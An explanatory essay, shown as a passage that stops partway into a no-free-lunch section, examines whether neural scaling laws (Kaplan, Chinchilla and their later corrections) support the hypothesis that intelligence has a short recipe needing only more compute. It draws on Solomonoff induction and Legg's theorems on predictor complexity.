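# Do scaling laws show that intelligence has a simple recipe that needs only more compute?

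## What a scaling law measures

Neural scaling laws are fitted equations that relate a neural network's prediction error to the network's size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. The best-known ones concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Error falls so regularly with scale that a company can train a set of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to plan a much larger model that it can afford to train only once.

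Some researchers go further and hold the scaling hypothesis, the claim that a short learning recipe we already have will produce general intelligence given enough compute and data. A learning recipe is all the choices people make about how to turn data and compute into a trained model: the architecture, the objective, the optimiser, and the rules for choosing data and training tasks. The rival coverage explanation is that scores rise because training covers more of what the tests contain, without a matching rise in general ability. Scaling curves measure something narrower than either claim.

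### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of them. The stage of training called pretraining starts with random parameters. An algorithm called the optimiser compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable, then repeats the process on more text.

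The loss is the average error of these predictions on text outside the training data. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, measured in nats. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 1.94 nats means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14% on average (geometric mean).

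Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, that gives the approximation most of the field uses:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The two famous scaling laws cover only pretraining. Developers now usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely, such as writing code that passes its tests.

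### A power law and its floor

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another: y = a × x^(−b). The coefficient a sets how high the curve sits and the exponent b sets how fast it falls. Multiplying x by ten always divides y by 10^b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b × log x, which is a straight line with slope −b.

Even an ideal predictor of text would have some loss, because many sentences have several reasonable next words. The realistic equation is therefore L = E + a × x^(−b), where E is the irreducible floor. On logarithmic axes this curve levels off towards E, and only the reducible loss, L − E, gives a straight line. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

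### The 2020 law and the Chinchilla law

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of about 0.076, and as a power of efficiently allocated compute with an exponent of about 0.050. These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss through compute alone would take about a million times more compute (2^(1/0.05)). Varying the network's ratio of width to depth fortyfold had only a slight effect on loss. The equations set no lower limit above zero on loss, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend had to flatten before loss reached zero.

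Two years later a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, the largest above 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this equation to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The floor of 1.69 nats represents the randomness of the text itself. The N term is the loss added by limiting a perfectly trained model to N parameters, and the D term is the further loss added by training on only D tokens.

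The team's model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its compute was 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The model-size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Added before rounding, they give a reducible loss of 0.247 and a total loss of 1.937. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the tokens, would use a hundred times the compute. The model-size term would shrink by a factor of 10^0.34 to 0.038 and the data term by a factor of 10^0.28 to 0.086, for a total loss of 1.814. The reducible loss would fall from 0.247 to 0.124, almost exactly half. Halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in compute.

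A hundred times the compute raises the typical probability of the right token from 14.4% to 16.3%, and the loss floor corresponds to 18.5%. On logarithmic axes, the slope of total loss against compute between these two models is about 0.014. Subtracting the floor from the loss first gives a slope of 0.15, about ten times steeper.

### Why the two laws disagreed

In practice, a scaling law helps divide a compute budget between model size and data. Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) describes the core question as "how to allocate precious compute optimally" between the two. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares model size to a telescope's aperture and training length to its exposure time. Training a very large model very briefly wastes its size, just as a very short exposure wastes a very wide mirror.

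The two studies reached different conclusions about how to divide compute between model size and data. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents near 0.50, so model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. The industry had followed the 2020 advice from Kaplan and colleagues. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

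Developers still quote the 20-to-1 ratio, often to support claims it doesn't justify. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may deliberately train a small model on far more data than the ratio implies, because a small model is cheaper to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how large a step the optimiser takes. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule for every run, whatever its length. Researchers later found that this reasonable explanation accounts for little of the disagreement.

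Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to the 2020 study's parameter count, which left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table is half of a small model with around ten million other parameters, but a negligible share of a large one. Leaving it out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster as the compute budget increases. When Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from the Chinchilla equation and restricted it to the model sizes used in 2020, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

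Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt something close to the 2020 set-up and corrected its choices in turn, over more than 900 training runs on two bodies of web text. The exponent for the best model size moved as follows:

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
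| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 set-up it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than an entire efficient training run for the smallest models, so those models needed extra data just to finish warmup. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested as the cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03.

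The two reconciliations weigh the causes differently, partly because they start from different figures. Pearce and Song tried to explain the published 0.73, which already included a correction for batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between updates). Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88. Both support Chinchilla's advice, and both attribute much of the error to counting choices that matter only in small models. The error didn't show at the scale of the experiments, but it became expensive for GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than the largest model in the 2020 study.

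### Errors in fitting and extrapolating

The Chinchilla equation also had faults. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the equation. The original curve-fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, and the original paper had then rounded the exponents. As a result, the published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, and the published equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the same team had used 20 for Chinchilla.

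The corrected equation has a floor of 1.82, a model-size term of 482 / N^0.348 and a data term of 2085 / D^0.366. For Chinchilla it gives a total loss of 1.974, close to the 1.937 above, but the reducible part is 0.157, more than a third less than the 0.247 in the published fit. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten removes 56% of the reducible part, so "roughly half" still holds. The floor is estimated in the same fit as the other terms and can't be observed directly, so two equations that give similar losses for existing models can give different estimates of how much further the loss can fall.

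The fitting method also affects the result. A popular method fixes a compute budget, trains models of several sizes, and fits a parabola to their losses to find the best size. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* documents systematic biases in this method, which DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used. A parabola is symmetric around its lowest point, but the Chinchilla equation at a fixed budget is symmetric only if its two exponents are equal. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt the equation itself. They found that it often fits markedly worse than curves that vary only model size or only data, and they see little theoretical basis for it.

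Such problems are hard to catch from the published literature. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers. Of these, 45 quantify a scaling law, 28 describe how they fitted the curve and 19 provide the analysis code. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas) estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models, and found little earlier work on how best to estimate them.

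Extrapolation magnifies all of this. The 2020 compute law drops below 1.69 nats at around 7 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than Chinchilla's training compute. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different text and different tokens, but a law without a floor must eventually predict an impossibly low loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that their own frontier was curved, because lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest runs gave different optimal model sizes. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and no further tests at intermediate scales.

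### When data run short

Weng separates scaling laws for a "data-infinite" region, where fresh text never runs out, from those for a data-limited one. The Chinchilla equation belongs to the data-infinite region because the training runs behind it made less than one full pass over their data. The Chinchilla team projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

If the supply of training data stopped at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term would stay at 0.163 however large the model became, and the loss could never fall below 1.853. Unlimited parameters would remove only a third of the reducible loss. A developer could train on the same text again, but the equation does not distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* summarise work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that the returns from repeated tokens decline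 predictably. More compute therefore produces the published improvement only if new data of similar quality are added too.

### What the equation leaves out

Interconnects' *Metaphors for what scaling may solve* defines scaling laws as "the numerical regression that charts language model computational resources versus test loss". The regression does not include tasks, reasoning or intelligence, so connecting loss to any of these takes separate evidence. Loss is an average over tokens, so a token in the decisive step of a proof counts as much as a comma. The shape of the curve also does not require a sophisticated model. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several of the main language results with two-layer transformers that processed 100 tokens at a time.

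The fitted curves in the Chinchilla experiment predicted that Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more data, would reach a lower loss than Gopher, and it did. Chinchilla also averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. But it did worse than Gopher in four of those subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The equation predicts only loss, so it could not have been used to identify those subjects in advance.

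## What it means to say that intelligence has a simple recipe

The scaling hypothesis depends on a simple recipe, but "simple" can describe the instructions for training a model, the trained model, or the work of finding those instructions.

### Short instructions, complex models

The instructions for training a model can be far shorter than the model itself. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, estimated that GPT-3 took 500 to 800 gigabytes to store, but an engineer could write out its architecture, objective and optimiser in a few pages.

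The standard measure of complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Anyone with the recipe, the training data and the random numbers used in training could in principle rebuild the trained model exactly. So, up to a constant:

complexity of the trained model ≤ recipe + training data + random numbers

Nearly all of the length on the right can come from the data, so a few pages of instructions can produce a model of hundreds of gigabytes. The constant depends on the programming language, because a program written in one language needs an interpreter to run in another. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that theorists often treat this constant as irrelevant, although it may matter in practice.

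The recipe includes the rules for choosing data but not the data themselves. OpenAI gathered text for GPT-2 by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, a rule that fits on one line and brings in millions of pages. If a developer instead commissions separate sets of practice tasks for spreadsheets, slides and web browsers, the recipe grows with every skill.

Intelligence has a simple recipe if a short description specifies a learning process that produces general intelligence from data and compute people can obtain, and the description needs no addition for each new ability. Nobody has set an exact limit for "short", but the available estimates are small. The programmer John Carmack bet in August 2022 that the code for AGI would run to tens of thousands of lines rather than millions, according to Transcript.lol. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle benchmark, has suggested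 fewer than 10,000 lines working on a large knowledge base, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of a March 2026 podcast.

A recipe this short could still be very hard to find. Carmack thought fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope. People can also overlook a recipe's value for decades. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, note that the basic algorithms of deep learning existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with larger datasets and graphics processors. An efficient program for human conversation might even exist but take exponential resources to find, a suggestion Scott Aaronson credits to Gil Kalai in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

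### A lookup table, evolution and brute force

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine with no recipe for learning. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies make sense. Each time a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine could keep up its side of any hour-long conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He says a machine with general principles of learning and problem solving built in would have intelligence of its own.

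The table fails the definition because its recipe is as long as the table. Aaronson allows a generous 10²⁰ bits for a conversation, which gives about 2 to the power 10²⁰ possible histories, too many for the table to fit in the observable universe. Some philosophers argue that a program small enough to fit could hold the same conversations only by using abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning.

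Gwern makes a similar argument about language models. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would take up, so memorising is easier at first. But web text contains far too many sums to memorise, and with enough data the most compact way to predict them is to add. This gives a reason to expect general methods where examples are plentiful, but much less reason to expect them for rare problems, where Gwern concedes that there may be too few examples to do better than memorise the answer.

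Natural selection is a much better candidate. Organisms copy themselves with small variations, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common. That rule has no separate parts for vision, language or planning, and it led to human intelligence. But it took billions of years and a whole planet of organisms, so it doesn't meet the condition that people can afford the compute. The planet also supplied a vast amount of varied experience, which the one-sentence rule leaves out, just as a training recipe leaves out its data.

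Evolution also produced a learner, the brain, so there are two recipes to consider, natural selection and the learning process it built into brains. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). A language model starts from random parameters, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions connected to its senses and muscles. On this view, comparing a model's trillions of training tokens with the words a child hears leaves out what the child inherited. Amodei still called the gap in data a genuine puzzle, but said it probably doesn't matter.

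The shortest recipe is to try every possible program and keep those that fit the evidence. Its best-known idealised form is AIXI, a mathematical agent that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis. AIXI gives simpler environments exponentially more weight, updates the weights as observations arrive, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent achieves a higher expected reward under that weighting, but no computer can run AIXI. Genewein and colleagues explain that algorithms can approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, but that the brute-force versions need very rapid growth in compute to make linear gains.

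Running every possible program of even a short length takes an impractical amount of compute. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, different programs of exactly 100 bits, which is about 12 characters of text. Running each for a single operation would take about two million times the compute that trained Chinchilla. Gwern notes that universal algorithms of this kind need computers bigger than the universe. Without a limit on compute, the claim that a short recipe exists would be easy to satisfy and of no use to an engineer. Genewein and colleagues do link the ideal to current practice, since training a large model to predict internet text can count as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression. They describe the resulting case for current methods as neither complete nor conclusive.

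### Three statements of the idea

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation eventually work best. In his examples, researchers built their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Others then overtook them by applying search or learning with far more compute. Massive search beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go some twenty years later.

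Sutton also distinguishes the recipe from what it produces. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concludes that people should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover those contents. This argument supports short recipes but doesn't show that anyone has the right one. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, describes him as unconvinced by language models. The chess example is also less clear than it looks. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, with heuristics and learned estimates of which positions are good.

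Shortly after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern went further than Sutton. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers find a scalable architecture they can apply fairly uniformly, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He thought researchers had already found such an architecture. He saw transformers as mostly a gain in efficiency and suspected that recurrent networks, an older design, would have worked too.

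In 2020 he attributed to DeepMind what he called the weak scaling hypothesis. On this view, AGI needs many algorithms, which researchers must invent and tune piece by piece, rather like rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. Scaling up improves each module but doesn't produce the missing ones.

Amodei's version is older than either essay. In 2017 he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he restated its list of seven ingredients in the interview with Patel:

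1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and breadth of the data.
4. The length of training.
5. An objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or earning reward for reaching a goal.
6. and 7. Normalisation and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable.

The list doesn't include architecture, and Amodei said that clever new methods don't matter very much. He counts reinforcement learning (RL) as part of the same hypothesis because the objective can be a reward. He reported that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks rises with the logarithm of training time.

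Broad training data is important in this account. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of literary text, generalised poorly to other kinds of text, and that models began to generalise only when trained on a broad sample of the internet. He could then give a model a list of house sizes and prices and it would continue the pattern, performing a crude linear regression on numbers it had never seen. He expects RL to generalise in the same way as developers extend it from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

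Writers on this subject use "strong" and "weak" in two incompatible ways. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin apply the words to different claims from Gwern's:

| | Weak scaling hypothesis | Strong scaling hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern | AGI needs many algorithms that people must invent, and each improves with scale | One scalable architecture is enough, and larger networks develop the rest |
| Rushing and Gomez-Lavin | Loss falls as a power law in compute | New abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls |

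Gwern's weak hypothesis is already a claim about how to build AGI. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the term for a claim about the loss curve only, which someone who thinks AGI is impossible could accept. They consider only this version falsifiable.

### Five premises

Put together, the case for having a simple recipe that needs only more compute rests on five premises:

1. A short recipe for general learning can exist.
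2. Loss falls predictably with scale because the recipe in use is a general learner.
3. Lower loss brings greater ability, at a cost people can pay.
4. The gains seen on benchmarks are general.
5. The recipe has stayed essentially the same while scale grew.

If all five hold, the past several years show a single general learner improving with scale, and there is good reason to expect more compute to improve it further. Each would damage the argument in a different way if it failed.

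Premise 1 is about what is possible, so mathematical limits on what short programs can predict are relevant to it. It could be true even if no existing recipe could lead to intelligence. Premise 2 is easy to confuse with the power law itself, but a smooth curve could come from the structure of the data instead.

Gwern had doubts about premise 3 before GPT-3. The reasoning seemed flawless to him, since a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand what people understand, but it also felt "too much like a magic trick". He thought that predicting text that well might require more text than exists, vastly larger models, or a different architecture. A model might also keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that the method worked, but he said he still didn't know what larger models would learn.

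The coverage explanation directly denies premise 4. In a passage quoted in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, Chollet describes the strategy behind current AI as preparing for everything "so you never need intelligence". He thinks this strategy must fail because the world keeps changing and nobody can prepare for all of it. His picture is less extreme than Block's table. According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he sees a language model as a store of millions of small programs, which it fetches and applies to new inputs. Such a model could be highly skilled at any task with suitable training data but unable to learn a new skill.

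Chollet's evidence was that GPT-4o scored only 5% on ARC, a set of puzzles meant to be unlike anything in training. That evidence has since become outdated. By Chollet's own account, as reported by Summify, reasoning models made a sudden advance on the first version of ARC, and agents later saturated the second. He credits the saturation to training loops with checkable rewards and doesn't take it as proof of greater fluid intelligence. We can't tell from the scores alone whether he is right, because general learning and wider training coverage would both raise them.

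Patel raised a related objection with Amodei, asking why companies build separate RL environments to teach models to use Slack or a web browser if models can learn on the fly as people do. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise, as happened with text, and doesn't aim to cover each skill. If Amodei is right, a model trained in enough environments should do well in unfamiliar ones, and developers should need fewer new environments per skill over time.

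Premise 5 ties the others to the phrase "needs only more compute". *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines the scaling hypothesis as the claim that greater scale will lead towards general intelligence, "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements". That qualification is modest, but it allows that more compute may not be enough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly threefold a year, mostly through many small changes. Researchers disagree about whether such changes only make the same recipe need less compute or add new ingredients.

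### Four positions

These premises separate four positions that a simple argument for or against scaling runs together:

| Position | 1. Short recipe can exist | 2. Loss falls because of it | 3. Lower loss brings ability affordably | 4. Gains are general | 5. Recipe stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exists and we have it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It exists and we lack it | Yes | No | Not far enough | Mostly no | Either |
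| There is none, but scale assembles the many parts | No | No | Yes | Yes, with enough parts | No |
| There is none, and scale only widens coverage | No | No | Only on covered tasks | No | Either |

Amodei believes we have the recipe, as Gwern did in 2020. Amodei gave a 90% chance that we will have what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining doubt is mostly about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

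Carmack thought in 2022, and Chollet thinks today, that a short recipe exists but we lack it. Chollet holds this view while also accepting the coverage explanation for current language models. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his preferred alternative, in which deep learning extracts reusable abstractions and suggests promising candidates, while a symbolic search assembles them into a program for each new problem. Sutton probably agrees that we lack the recipe. Patel, with some hesitation, paraphrases Sutton's objection as being that a true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and custom-made environments to learn Excel.

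The third position, that scale assembles many parts, differs from the first because it requires people to keep adding data, tasks or components for particular abilities until the collection is broad enough to count as general. If a short, fixed recipe led a network to develop all the parts by itself, that recipe would be simple under the definition, however messy the resulting network. Gwern's weak hypothesis, in which researchers invent the modules, is close to the third position. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also argues for specialised structure, on the grounds that scaling laws don't show that one architecture can supply every missing kind of computation. The third position could describe a workable but expensive route to AGI, which critics of the simple recipe sometimes overlook.

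Some people think that scale only widens a model's coverage and never makes it general. Some of them doubt that general intelligence is a single thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls such people pluralists and contrasts them with realists, who think intelligence is one universal capacity. Realists read scaling laws as a sign of convergence on a universal algorithm, while pluralists read them as evidence that developers have become good at optimising for their own benchmarks.

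A pluralist can still accept a short recipe, however. Desert ants, one of the examples Oldenburg and colleagues discuss, find their way home by tracking distance and direction, which works well on featureless ground but poorly in a forest. Natural selection, itself a short rule, produced both this method and the landmark-based navigation of other animals. Evidence that minds contain many specialised parts is therefore evidence about what a recipe produces, and doesn't settle how long the recipe is.

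Surveys only about whether scaling will work don't show which of these positions experts hold. In a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, based on a survey of 475 experts, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. Respondents could have said "unlikely" because they thought a better recipe was a few insights away, or because they thought no short recipe would ever be enough. Some may also have changed their minds since the AI proof of blowup in the forced Navier–Stokes equations in 2026.

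## Whether a short recipe for general learning can exist

Premise 1 claims only that a short recipe for general learning is possible. Mathematicians can define a fully general predictor in a few lines, but they have proved that no computer can run it and that any predictor a computer can run must fail on some data. Brains provide empirical evidence for the premise, since each one grows from a limited set of inherited instructions.

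### A short rule that no computer can run

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of predicting any sequence of symbols, which researchers now call Solomonoff induction. Imagine writing a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each bit. Any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so short programs turn up far more often than long ones. The weight of a sequence x is the chance that a program written this way prints something that begins with x:

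M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Comparing the weight M of the sequence so far followed by a 0 with that of the same sequence followed by a 1 gives a prediction of the next bit. Each observation eliminates the programs that printed something else, and the remaining programs determine the next prediction, with shorter ones counting for more. A sequence with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can print it, therefore gets a high weight.

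If any computable process generates the data, these predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability one. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that the result concerns probabilities, so the method doesn't predict each toss of a fair coin, and that the guarantee does not automatically extend to transformers. The method also needs little data to learn. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the standard bound on its total loss, which exceeds that of any competing predictor by at most the logarithm of one over the competitor's weight. If the competitor's program is a billion bits long, the excess is at most about a billion bits, or 690 million nats, however long the sequence. Averaged over the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, that would be at most 0.0005 nats per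 token.

The rule can be this short because it ignores how much computation it requires. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approximate M ever more closely, but as Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a later approximation of the prediction may be worse than an earlier one. Getting an actual prediction requires stopping at some point, and a definite rule for when to stop turns the method into an ordinary computable predictor, which no longer has the guarantee.

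The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that the loss is unavoidable. For any computable predictor, a computer can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, the computer chooses a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less.

### Legg's theorems

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a short computable predictor could learn all the *simple* sequences, even if it failed on complicated ones. He measured a sequence's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity. He gave the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes.

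His central theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant that doesn't depend on n. The proof builds on the same trick as Putnam's:

1. Take any predictor p. Write a program that runs p on the empty sequence and outputs the opposite bit, runs p on that bit and outputs the opposite of its next prediction, and so on.
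2. The predictor gets every bit of this contrarian sequence wrong, so it can't learn it.
3. The program consists of p and a few fixed instructions. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than p.
4. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the contrarian sequence must be more complex than n. So p must have a complexity of at least about n.

Random guessing doesn't help the predictor, because the program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and output the less likely bit.

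This seems to count against premise 1. A recipe a million bits long must fail on some sequence that a program of about a million bits can generate, no matter how much compute and data the recipe gets. Legg concluded that very powerful predictors must be complex, and so must very powerful reinforcement learners, because they have to predict rewards. He also proved that in any consistent formal system there is a level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor is this powerful, even though such predictors exist. He expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental eventually.

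But the theorem covers only the worst case. A predictor that always answers 0 can learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, no matter how complex its beginning is. A slightly better predictor can learn a random string of a billion bits that repeats forever. Simple predictors can therefore learn some sequences far more complex than themselves, and the theorem doesn't establish how often they will encounter one they can't learn.

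Legg showed that a predictor slightly longer than n bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and stores one number, the count of those programs that go on printing forever. It waits until that many have printed enough symbols, then predicts from one that matches the data. The stored number takes up nearly all of the predictor's length, and the predictor contains no skills, no facts about the world and no separate part for vision or language. The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that intelligence needs many hand-built components.

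### What a time limit changes

Another of Legg's results removes most of this obstacle to a short recipe. One fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence, however complex, that some program generates fast enough. Fast enough means that, from some point on, the program takes fewer than 2^n steps to print the first n symbols. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and discards those whose output doesn't match. It then takes the first remaining program in a fixed order and predicts the symbol that program prints next. Eventually it settles on a program that is right from then on.

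By the hundredth symbol, this time limit already allows the generator 2^100 steps, far more than Chinchilla's entire training took. The short predictor would fail to learn a sequence only if generating it repeatedly exceeded the limit as the sequence grew longer. Such a sequence would be practically impossible to compute, so no process that people could observe for long would produce it.

So compute can replace a longer program, but it takes an enormous amount. After just 100 bits, the short predictor would be running about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all, roughly 10³⁷ times Chinchilla's training compute. Legg acknowledged that prediction becomes trivial when only the generator has a time limit, and suggested that a realistic theory might have to restrict the predictor too and consider how quickly it learns.

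Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied predictors that give less weight to programs that are long or slow. Their version weights each program by 2^(−length) divided by its running time. If a program generates a sequence in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length), this predictor makes only a logarithmic number of errors. Computing the predictions still takes exponential time on such a sequence, and up to doubly exponential time in general.

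An older version by Jürgen Schmidhuber needs only polynomial time on such sequences, but that time can still be impractically long. It divides its time among all programs and halves a program's share for every extra bit of length, so each bit in the program that explains the data doubles the search time. The search is already impractical when that program is only 100 bits long.

Limiting the predictor's compute also means there are again sequences it can't learn. Generating the contrarian sequence takes little more compute than running the predictor at each step, so a program with slightly more compute can always generate a sequence that the predictor gets wrong. Pseudorandom generators from cryptography are a less contrived example. They stretch a short secret seed into a long sequence, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no polynomial-time method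 can predict the output noticeably better than guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist. If they do, a short, fast program can produce data that a general learner with limited compute can't learn to predict.

But a human brain would fail on them too, and so would a program with a million handwritten modules, unless one of the modules contained the seed. These failures are therefore no reason to prefer a long recipe to a short one. The important question is whether a short recipe can avoid exhaustive search on the problems people care about.

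A short recipe for learning can work in board games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned from only the rules of each game and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, without any human games. Finzi and colleagues note that both are simple to describe, yet they produced large networks that play at a superhuman level. These networks therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, despite their size. They object that this measure doesn't capture what the networks learned, because an observer with limited compute can't simply work out good play from the rules. They propose measuring epiplexity instead, which is the amount of structure that such an observer can extract from data. AlphaZero shows that a short recipe can produce skill with a practical amount of compute, but the rules of Go allow unlimited practice with perfect scoring, and most subjects offer nothing like that.

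### No free lunch

No-free-lunch theorems provide another argument against general learners, one that doesn't depend on program length. According to these theorems, all learners perform equally well on average across all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known version, in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all yes-or-no classification problems.

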